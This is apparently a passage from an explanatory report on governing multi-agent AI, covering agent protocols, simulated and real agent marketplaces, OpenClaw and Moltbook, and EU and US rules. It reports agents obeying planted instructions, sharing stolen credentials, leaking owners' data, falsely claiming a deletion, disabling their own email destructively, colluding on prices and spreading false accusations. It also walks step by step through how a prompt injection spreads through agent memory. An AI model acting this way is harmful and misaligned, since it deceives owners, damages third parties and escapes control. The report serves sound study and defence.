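| Authorisation | The owner can narrow or withdraw permissions at any step | A deal commits both companies, so neither can undo it alone | If an agent copied itself to other computers, nobody could shut down every copy |
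| Oversight | Reviewers can see everything but may not keep up | Each company sees only its own agents, so the platform has to watch for patterns across them | Nobody sees the whole, and agents may drift into shorthand that people can't read |
| Evaluation | The owner can test the whole system in a sandbox | Companies have to test together or build imitations of each other's agents | The other agents are unknown, and tests go out of date as the population changes |

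A company that moves from singular to federated governance can lose the power to reverse its agent's mistakes on its own, as one of Reid and colleagues' examples shows. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, and negotiations with a supplier's agent take several days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. If both agents belonged to the same company, the manager could cancel the order. Because the supplier is a separate company and may already have set the stock aside, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented this by making its agent check the limit again before committing, but only the marketplace could have given every buyer a cooling-off period.

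A company can also move to a different level without noticing. If it builds a customer service agent for people and a customer sends their own agent instead, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't govern. Its tests with human customers may be of little use in predicting how the two agents will behave together.

Deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, even within the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted. The exception was coding agents that start helper agents. Some customer service systems passed a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent was active at a time. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice, so the sample is small. Trade between companies was usually automated on only one side. Walmart, for example, used agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still represented the suppliers.

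### The standards that connect agents

Suppose a company's agent has to buy 20 office chairs. Three published standards could cover different parts of the job.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's harness requests a list of tools from a server, and the server returns a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The model can then call any of them, for example to look up a furniture budget. Without a common standard, developers would have to write a separate connection for every pair of harness and tool.

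Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects one agent to another. The furniture supplier's agent publishes a description of what it can do and how to reach it. The buyer's agent sends it a task, here a request for a quote. The supplier's agent may ask which colour the buyer wants before it returns the price. Neither company has to reveal its agent's model, instructions or tools.

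The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025, handles purchases made through AI agents. The buyer's agent sends the shop a list of items, and the shop replies with the total and the delivery options. Once the buyer confirms, the agent passes on a payment token with limits on where it can be used and how much can be charged to it. The shop then charges the token and accepts or declines the order. Google's payment standard, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to record what a buyer has authorised.

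In June 2025 Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, and that December Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund there. Agent payments reached ordinary customers soon afterwards. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete a purchase. The shop and the banks involved can tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

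Identity is further behind. Reid and colleagues note that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. They also warn that vendors may adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, so that their agents can't work together. Even a perfect connection guarantees only that a message arrives in the right format. Two agents can both format a "deadline" field correctly but use it for different things, so companies have to agree separately on what it means.

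### A simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. The customers and businesses were all fictional, and the businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The small version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 and 300.

Each customer wanted between one and three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent went through four steps:

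1. It searched a catalogue of businesses.
2. It sent messages to some of them to ask about prices and features.
3. It received proposals from the businesses' agents.
4. It accepted a proposal by paying for it.

Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business supplies everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average and a table outside. V is then $22. An agent that pays $9 at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores 13, while one that pays $9 at a restaurant without it scores −9. The sum of the customers' scores is the market's consumer welfare.

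The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with smaller open models, and ran each experiment five times. When the agents wrote their own search queries, the leading companies' models did better than choosing at random among businesses that sold the right items, and better than choosing the cheapest of these without checking other features. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. So the agents could find out what they needed by asking, provided they were talking to suitable businesses.

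Longer lists of search results made the outcome worse. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the list from 3 results to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all but didn't get better results.

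Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents' tendency to accept early offers is part of the explanation. A longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes a poor offer more likely to arrive early. The models chose the first of three equal proposals 60% to 100% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would choose it about a third of the time. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but that is too high for at least one case. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

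Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the others are equally good, but it does if a better one is still on its way. It could do more harm once sellers notice the habit, because they would gain more by replying faster than by lowering their prices. Sellers didn't start competing on speed in the experiment, since neither side learned from earlier purchases.

A market operator might prevent the problem by holding proposals for a minute and delivering them together. A related test suggests this would help some models more than others. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the restaurant listed third 57.1% of the time and the contractor listed third 66.7% of the time.

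The researchers also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards or customer reviews and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some businesses planted instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two of the small open models were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and they often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it planted instructions. A buyer whose agent runs on a weaker model could therefore lose money in the same market where another buyer's agent is safe.

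All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The method will probably remain useful after these results are out of date, because it can reveal effects that a test of one agent answering shopping questions would miss.

### A real market with unequal agents

For *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a one-week marketplace for staff in its San Francisco office, with real goods and money and with Claude agents acting for both buyers and sellers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, the agents completed 186 transactions for a total of just over $4,000, or about $21.50 each.

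Some of the 69 participants had agents that ran on Opus, and others had agents that ran on Haiku, a weaker model. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each gap is more than a tenth of the average price. Participants with Haiku agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage, so they had little reason to complain or ask for a better agent.

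The participants were colleagues trading inexpensive things in one office, which probably made them more trusting than strangers. All the agents also came from one vendor. The experiment is good evidence that unequal agents can produce unequal deals, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be between two vendors' best models, or in a negotiation over a house.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

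*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the ways groups of agents fail into three kinds, based on what the agents want and whether they cooperate. In miscoordination, they share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate where they should. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete or work separately.

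Miscoordination is common even among agents with one owner. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination. In their example, a chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney without saying where the contractor is. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with a required field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask. Two companies can also use such a form if they agree on its fields.

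Agents may understand each other perfectly and still conflict, and a form doesn't help with that. In GovSim, a simulation that Reid and colleagues describe, agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource, such as a fishery, within a short time, although a sustainable strategy was available. A company that tells its own agent to hold back will leave more for the others, so whoever sets the shared rules has to impose the limit.

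Collusion is harder to stop because the agents' owners may profit from it. Several sellers' pricing agents could each learn that rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise. The agents could then settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Ordinary pricing software seems to have done something similar at German petrol stations. Reid and colleagues cite research showing that margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors after stations adopted it. Customers pay the higher prices, so the sellers have little reason to look for the problem. A marketplace can watch for prices that move together, but it then has to rule out innocent causes, such as a rise in the wholesale price.

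The categories are useful because they point to different remedies, but some cases fit them better than others. OpenAI's test agents colluded in this sense when they shared stolen credentials. An instruction that an outsider plants and one agent passes to the next is harder to classify, since the agents may have no conflicting goals and no intention of working together.

### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

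Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that training each agent to behave well is not enough. The essay opens with a hundred fishing boats whose crews hear that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with a full catch, which gives the rest a reason to ignore the next warning. If a tenth of the remaining cautious captains changed their minds after each such trip, fewer than half the fleet would still turn back after six trips.

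A company whose honest negotiating agent keeps losing deals to dishonest ones may replace it with a dishonest one. This risk is greatest in an open environment, where a cheat can return under a new name. Under shared rules, a marketplace can fine or suspend a dishonest agent's owner, but only if it detects the cheating and knows who the owner is.

The essay's stronger claim is that a group can behave badly even when all its members behave well. Gradient Institute (2025) made the same claim in an earlier report. The fishing story doesn't support it, because some of the boats behave badly. The insurance example is better evidence, because every agent finds its customer a cheaper policy, as it should, and together they make prices swing back and forth.

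Even a well-behaved insurance agent that considers what would happen if all the others switched too can't see how many are about to do so. If it alone held back, its customer would pay more and the market would be no steadier. A short delay before each switch takes effect would give insurers time to respond, but only someone with authority over the whole market can impose one.

The claim is therefore right, but it's easy to blame the group for harm that individual agents caused. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that the company was outside their assignment, so much of the damage would have been avoided if they had behaved better. The group still mattered, because at least one agent held back until another told it to go ahead. In the simulated market, a tester could discover the preference for first offers by showing one agent three proposals, and a developer could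 then try to train it away. But the tester couldn't learn from one agent how hundreds of sellers would change their behaviour to exploit that preference. Bariach and Law themselves accept that safer agents make a safer environment more likely.

Companies that share a market could look for such effects by testing their agents together before deploying them. If the others refuse, a company can run several copies of its own agent against one another, as Reid and colleagues suggest. This costs little and may reveal a price spiral or a race to reply first. But copies of one agent interpret words the same way and bargain equally well, so the test will probably miss the misunderstandings and one-sided deals that arise between different agents.

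## OpenClaw and Moltbook: personal agents on the open internet

Private individuals now run agents too, and these may deal with strangers' agents without the shared rules that companies trading through a marketplace can agree on. Many people use OpenClaw, a free program that turns an AI model into a personal assistant with access to its owner's computer. In early 2026, thousands of owners connected their assistants to Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, where posts about a new religion and the end of humanity made headlines. The forum shows how text can travel between agents whose owners have never met, but it is weak evidence that agents organise themselves.

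### An agent on its owner's computer

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. OpenClaw is a harness without its own model. According to its documentation, the owner can choose a model from a vendor such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or run one locally so that no data leaves the machine.

The central program, called the gateway, runs all the time on a Mac, a Linux computer or a rented server. The owner writes to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the gateway combines the message with the chat history, the permitted tools and the agent's "skills", which are instructions for particular tasks, and sends all of this to the model.

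*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that the agent can reach files, the command line, the web browser and other applications. On a personal computer, this access includes every file, password and logged-in service by default. OpenClaw has a sandbox, but it is off by default in version 2.0, released in August 2026.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the agent remembers things and how it can start work unprompted. Its memory consists of text files, including one for lasting facts and a log for each day. Other files hold its personality and operating instructions, which the gateway adds to the model's input on every turn. The agent can edit all these files, so a sentence it saves while working for one person can later change what it does for another.

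By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and the agent messages its owner only if an item needs attention. The agent can also run jobs at set times, such as a morning briefing.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a nonprofit foundation was to look after the project. In *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, Osawa and Drew describe volunteers torn between keeping it an experiment and making it a tool companies can rely on. The project has since moved towards being a tool for companies. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports changes to installation, memory and security. The software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

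### A forum for agents

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with comments, votes and communities for different topics. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, announced a religion called "Crustafarianism" and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", a term for the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control.

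Security researchers soon found Moltbook had left its database open. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, an average of about 88 agents each. The exposed data included the agents' access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Outsiders could also post as any agent, so a post under an agent's name did not prove the agent had written it. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access.

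The site later added a puzzle that a model can solve much faster than a person, but a person can get past it by having a model solve it. In June, Moltbook listed about 2.9 million registered agents and described 207,000 of them (7%) as human-verified.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook on 10 March. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days of activity, shows no visible change in the amount of posting around that date. The forum was still running in late 2026.

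### How much of the posting people directed

Li tried to separate agents acting on a schedule from agents that people had prompted. OpenClaw agents typically checked Moltbook every four hours or more, so Li expected an agent left alone to post at fairly regular intervals. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours has a CoV of about 0.16. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.5. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

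| Timing of posts | Li's interpretation | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| In between | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Irregular | Influenced by people | 54.8% |

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in the data had the five posts needed for this test, so the table leaves out more than four-fifths of them. The classification is also uncertain. An agent may decide at some heartbeats that it has nothing to post, which makes its timing irregular even when no person intervenes. A person can also write a script that posts promotional messages every four hours.

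Li checked the method against the 44-hour shutdown, but the paper gives two conflicting versions of which accounts came back first. In one, the irregular accounts did, because the regular agents had to wait for their owners to reconnect them. In the other, the regular agents did, because they needed no manual work. The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) takes the more cautious view that public posts alone can't show how much came from people and how much from agents.

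The evidence about the most famous posts is stronger because it doesn't depend only on timing. Li cites an investigation which found that several viral screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions to them. None of the six viral themes Li examined began with a clearly regular account.

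Someone also flooded the forum with comments. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's main count, almost entirely on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that a script was posting them.

### Did the agents organise themselves?

For a group to organise itself, its members need to respond to one another and build on what others have done, not just post in the same place. Li found little of this. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only about 1% of the links between agents ran both ways, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks.

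Later studies describe a similar pattern. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit and finds that agents mostly broadcast, while Reddit's users have far more back-and-forth exchanges. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likens the site to a collection of blogs and finds little sign of lasting relationships.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, give more weight to the similarities. In 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, they found several statistical patterns typical of human communities, such as a few accounts producing much of the activity and interest in a post fading over time. But such patterns can arise without any organisation, since four scripted accounts are enough to make activity very unequal.

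*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the agents merely imitated human forums or had a different kind of social life. The public data can't rule out the latter, but they give no strong reason to believe it. They also don't show that agents are unable to organise. The OpenAI test agents that organised in July had similar tasks and a practical reason to pool their work, whereas most agents on Moltbook had no common job.

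### Six agents and twenty testers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Each agent had its own isolated machine and shared chat servers with people and other agents. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Most of the paper's eleven main case studies describe failures, but in one, two agents worked together to solve a problem with downloading research papers.

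| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Obeying strangers | An agent gave someone who was not its owner a list of 124 emails |
| Revealing private details | An agent passed on an email containing its owner's bank details |
| Reporting false success | An agent claimed to have deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox |
| Wasting resources | Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days |
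| Mistaking identity | An agent accepted an impostor as its owner and wiped its own memory files |
| Spreading bad instructions | An agent shared a stranger's rules with another agent, unprompted |

The false report of a deletion began when a researcher asked an agent to protect a made-up password. The agent disabled its own email program to do so, which destroyed its owner's setup but left the message on the email provider's server. It later described the episode on Moltbook, where another agent put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password. The owner had no say in the listing and no obvious way to appeal it.

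The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to broadcast harmful instructions to others, even when a tester disguised them. Links that carry bad instructions between agents can also carry warnings. Another agent warned a fellow agent that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed to be more careful.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the testers set out to cause them and the agents had few restrictions. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the worst damage involved one Kimi agent, but the researchers didn't give both models the same tests, so the results can't show which is safer. An OpenClaw owner who picks a newer model can't assume that it would fail in the same ways or that it would do better.

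The isolated machines also limited the harm. An agent making the same mistakes on a personal computer could damage its owner's files and accounts. The owners could often repair the damage, and in one case an owner reversed an agent's promise to a tester with a single message. But an owner has to notice the problem first, and an agent with a heartbeat may be working while its owner is asleep.

### One harmful message, step by step

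Suppose someone wants to damage a small charity.

1. A post on Moltbook falsely accuses the charity of stealing donations and asks agents to warn others. Readers can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote it. Moltbook could remove the post, but it would first have to know that the claim is false.
2. An agent reads the post during a heartbeat. The post works as a prompt injection if the model treats the request as one of its owner's instructions.
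3. The agent saves the accusation in its memory file without noting where it came from. Now only the owner is in a good position to find and delete it.
4. A week later, another person's agent emails to ask about charities, and the first agent repeats the accusation. The second agent has never seen the forum.
5. Moltbook deletes the post. The copies in memory files and mailboxes remain.

Shapira and colleagues saw parts of this happen. An impostor got one agent to email its whole contact list a false accusation against a named man. The agent also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for another reason. The recipients worked with the researchers and asked about the message within minutes. Strangers might have believed the accusation, and their agents might have passed it on.

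Whether a message keeps spreading depends on how many agents see it and how many accept it. If each agent that accepts the message passes it to k others, and a share p of those accept it and pass it on in turn, then every round is R times the size of the last:

R = k × p

With 20 recipients and 4% accepting, R is 0.8, and an average of about five agents accept the message before it dies out. At 6%, R is 1.2, and the message can keep spreading until it runs short of new agents. These numbers are illustrative. In the same way, if an update makes a widely used model slightly more likely to accept such messages, a message that used to die out may start to spread.

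Some evidence from Moltbook is reassuring. Li estimates that the features of an opening post fade quickly as agents reply to one another. In threads that people seem to have started, only about 30% would remain after one round of replies. But exact copies and notes in memory files don't fade, and a broadcast can reach many agents without any conversation. Li cites an analysis that found prompt injections in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. At that rate, an agent reading 30 random items would have about a 55% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.974³⁰).

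The text may also reach agents that never visit the forum. *The Moltbook Files* notes that developers often collect social media posts as training data without checking who wrote them, so one agent's post could influence a later model.

### Why nobody can switch everything off

OpenAI could have stopped all of its test agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The power to stop agents like OpenClaw's is split among several parties.

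An owner can stop their own agent. Meta can close Moltbook, but the agents would keep running. During the 44-hour shutdown in February, they lost one place to post, but their email, browsers and files were unaffected. The OpenClaw Foundation can publish a safer version, but it can't make owners install it, and anyone can run a modified copy because the code is open. A model vendor can cut off a customer, but OpenClaw can switch to another vendor's model when one fails, and an owner with a local model doesn't need a vendor. If most owners rely on a few large vendors, those vendors acting together would come closest to being able to stop all the agents.

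Moltbook at least has an owner that can ban accounts. Another forum for agents, 1F916, has no logins or accounts, and nothing stops people from posting by hand, according to its front page (quoted in Rheingold, 2026). Each participant's only identifier is a cryptographic key, which can show that two posts came from the same source but not who is responsible for them.

Even in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment, an owner can limit what their agent does with a stranger's text. For example, one agent could read public forums without access to email or private files, while a second handles the owner's accounts and has no access to the forums. OpenClaw lets an owner run separate agents with separate workspaces, but this protects the owner only if the two agents can't read each other's notes.

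### Was the danger exaggerated?

Li argues that the stories about awakening machines were overwhelmingly the work of people. Shapira and colleagues' findings also support the sceptics, since a network of agents like the ones they studied would be unlikely to plan a revolt. The agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to act on their own, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. Their heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed, but they showed no more initiative after the researchers updated the software.

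An agent can do harm without planning anything. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook and describes two spam campaigns. Even if people were behind some of this activity, the risk to an owner whose agent read the posts was just as real. In February 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about an agent elsewhere on the internet that had publicly attacked a person's reputation to get its code accepted into an open-source project.

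The sceptics are right about the claims that made Moltbook famous, but the exposed database and the failures in *Agents of Chaos* are better reasons for concern. Both involved ordinary weaknesses, such as missing access controls and agents that obeyed the wrong person, and neither required agents with goals of their own.

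## What regulators count as an AI system or an agent

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines AI models and AI systems, and places different duties on the suppliers of each. Regulators have tried to describe agents in their guidance, but they use the term "agentic AI" in different ways. In the United States, federal agencies have begun calling all AI "Super Intelligence", although the legal definition of AI hasn't changed.

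### Models and systems in the AI Act

The Act came into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out its main definitions. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many other products.

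A model usually becomes part of an AI system when a company adds an interface. GPT-6 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a system, and OpenAI has duties for both. HubSpot builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, so HubSpot has the duties of a system provider, while OpenAI keeps its duties for the model. A business that uses Breeze is a "deployer" and has some duties of its own.

| What the duty depends on | Who bears it | Main requirement | Applies from |
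|---|---|---|---|
| A banned practice, such as harmful manipulation | System providers and deployers | Not to supply or use AI in this way | Already in force |
| A general-purpose model | Model provider | Give information to companies that build on the model | Already in force |
| A model with "systemic risk" | Model provider | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Already in force |
| A system that interacts with people | System provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
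| A high-risk system | Mainly the system provider | Manage risks; meet standards of accuracy, robustness and security | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking these systems were behind schedule. The Act's most demanding rules for systems therefore did not yet apply at the end of 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Act's bans and its duties on general-purpose models were not postponed.

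A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The test depends on what the system is for, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it can delete a company's records.

Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 limit a provider's ability to avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product narrowly. Under the guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

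An agent's abilities matter more in the rules for models. A model may have systemic risk if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models and could cause serious harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when regulators judge whether it has systemic risk.

Providers of these models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires them to test a model in realistic conditions, including with tools and a scaffold where relevant, so grading its answers to a list of chat prompts isn't enough. It also requires them to consider risks such as collusion with other AI systems.

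### What "agentic AI" means to different authorities

In *Agentic AI*, an article for France's data protection authority, the CNIL, Darous (2026) compares official descriptions of agents. He notes that a February 2026 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, identifies around ten definitions of agents or agentic AI. The table summarises five that Darous discusses and applies each to a single coding agent.

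| Body | "AI agent" | "Agentic AI" | Is one coding agent "agentic AI"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A system that processes information from its environment and acts on it | Sometimes means several agents combined | Unclear |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | A single system that can perform certain tasks autonomously | Coordinates several agents | No |
| AEPD, Spain's data protection authority | An AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives | One or more agents with different reasoning patterns | Yes |
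| ICO, Britain's data protection authority | Software that carries out tasks with varying sophistication and autonomy | A language model or similar model integrated with tools | Yes |
| CIANum, a French advisory council | A program that uses AI models to make decisions or act | The same definition; CIANum prefers this term | Yes |

Darous concludes that the institutions generally agree that agentic AI means several agents working together, but the definitions he quotes don't support this very well. The Spanish definition covers "one or more agents", the British one requires only a model with tools, and the French council doesn't distinguish between the two terms.

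These differences can affect statistics. If most companies in a country use one coding agent each, agentic AI will appear common in a survey that uses the Spanish definition and rare in one that uses the European Data Protection Supervisor's. Neither would be wrong, but a reader who compared them might think that use had suddenly risen or fallen.

The authorities also leave unclear how little a system can do and still count as an agent. Read literally, the ICO's definition of an agent includes a program that backs up files every night. Inria, a French computing research institute, has a stricter definition, which requires autonomy in action rather than just access to information. A chatbot that only searches the web would not meet Inria's definition, but it could count as agentic AI under the ICO's because it combines a model with a tool. People often add to the confusion by calling even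 a simple chatbot a "conversational agent".

CIANum tries to avoid a single cut-off by grading systems on five levels, from programs that follow fixed rules to those that complete a whole task without human intervention. In August 2026 Darous said that systems built on models like ChatGPT's had not yet reached the top level. Anthropic's second Fermat team, which proved the theorem without a researcher's guidance during the run, seems to have reached it for at least one kind of task.

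A useful classification would separate systems when the difference affects people. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) apply this test to government AI in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. They identify five types, including agentic systems, and argue that classifying AI only by its use can hide important differences. For example, a system that predicts crime and one that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first could share a risk category but differ in how well officials can explain the systems' decisions. Of the research papers the team reviewed, 41% drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support.

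### Three arrangements under the AI Act

Suppose a college uses a chatbot with web search, supplied by OpenAI, to answer students' questions. OpenAI has the duties for both the model and the system, including the duty to make sure students know they are talking to AI. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* reports that the Commission's guidance on this duty gives chatbots and agents as examples. Web search doesn't put the chatbot in a different legal category.

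If the college starts using the chatbot to decide which applicants to admit, that use falls in one of the eight high-risk areas. Once the high-risk rules apply, the college could become the system's legal provider by changing its intended purpose. OpenAI would then have to give the college technical documents, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless OpenAI had clearly specified that customers must not adapt the chatbot for high-risk uses. If OpenAI had never properly excluded such uses, the chatbot could have been high-risk from the start, and OpenAI itself would have had the provider's duties.

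**A code-running agent** can involve a different company in each legal role. If EU law had applied to the deletion of PocketOS's database, Anthropic would have been the model provider, Cursor's developer the system provider and PocketOS the deployer. The Act would have required little of Cursor's developer, because neither the transparency duties nor the high-risk duties applied in April 2026. Even after 2027, an agent sold only for programming would probably not count as high-risk, including one that could delete large amounts of data.

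Which EU authority supervises a system also depends on whether the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. If so, the EU's AI Office generally supervises it. The Office would therefore supervise Anthropic as the provider of Claude Code, while a national authority would supervise the provider of a rival agent built on the same Claude model. National authorities generally still supervise businesses that use either agent. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system like Claude Code, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

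**When agents of two firms make a deal**, each agent has its own model provider, system provider and deployer. That can mean six parties, none of which is the provider of the negotiation as a whole. If a buyer's agent orders servers from a supplier's agent, the Act's transparency duty doesn't require the agents to identify themselves to each other, because that duty protects people. Buying servers isn't one of the high-risk uses either, so the agents would have no legal standard of accuracy to meet.

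If the agents colluded on prices, the most relevant duty in the AI Act could fall on the model providers, because the code of practice tells them to consider collusion when they assess systemic risk. But the providers would know less about the deal than anyone else involved. The firms themselves would have to look to other laws and to their contract or marketplace rules. Digital Watch's *AI agents test limits of EU rules* reports that legal experts see difficulties with contracts and liability too.

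### The American change of name

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The FDA (2026), the American regulator of food and medicines, says the order defines the new term as everything that the existing legal definition of AI covers. The FDA adopted the term in new documents on 16 November, but still uses "artificial intelligence" when it quotes laws. It says the order creates no new requirements for companies that submit information to it.

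The definition in the US Code covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The European definition also mentions content as an output and allows for implicit objectives. The American wording covers even agents that take on goals from other agents, as OpenAI's test agents did in July, provided they can also work towards objectives that people set, which those agents could.

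The new name is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that far surpasses people. Under the order, a spam filter also counts as Super Intelligence because it predicts which emails are unwanted. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. A reader who applied the order's definition would think his proposal covered spam filters too.

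The order doesn't bind Congress or the states, and California has told its agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Even federal agencies use both terms, sometimes on the same web page. The legal definition could still change, because the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one for "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deadline was 28 November, but on 6 December Giella still gave the US Code definition.

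### Does treating agents as systems leave gaps?

In November 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the AI Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, but doesn't mention actions.

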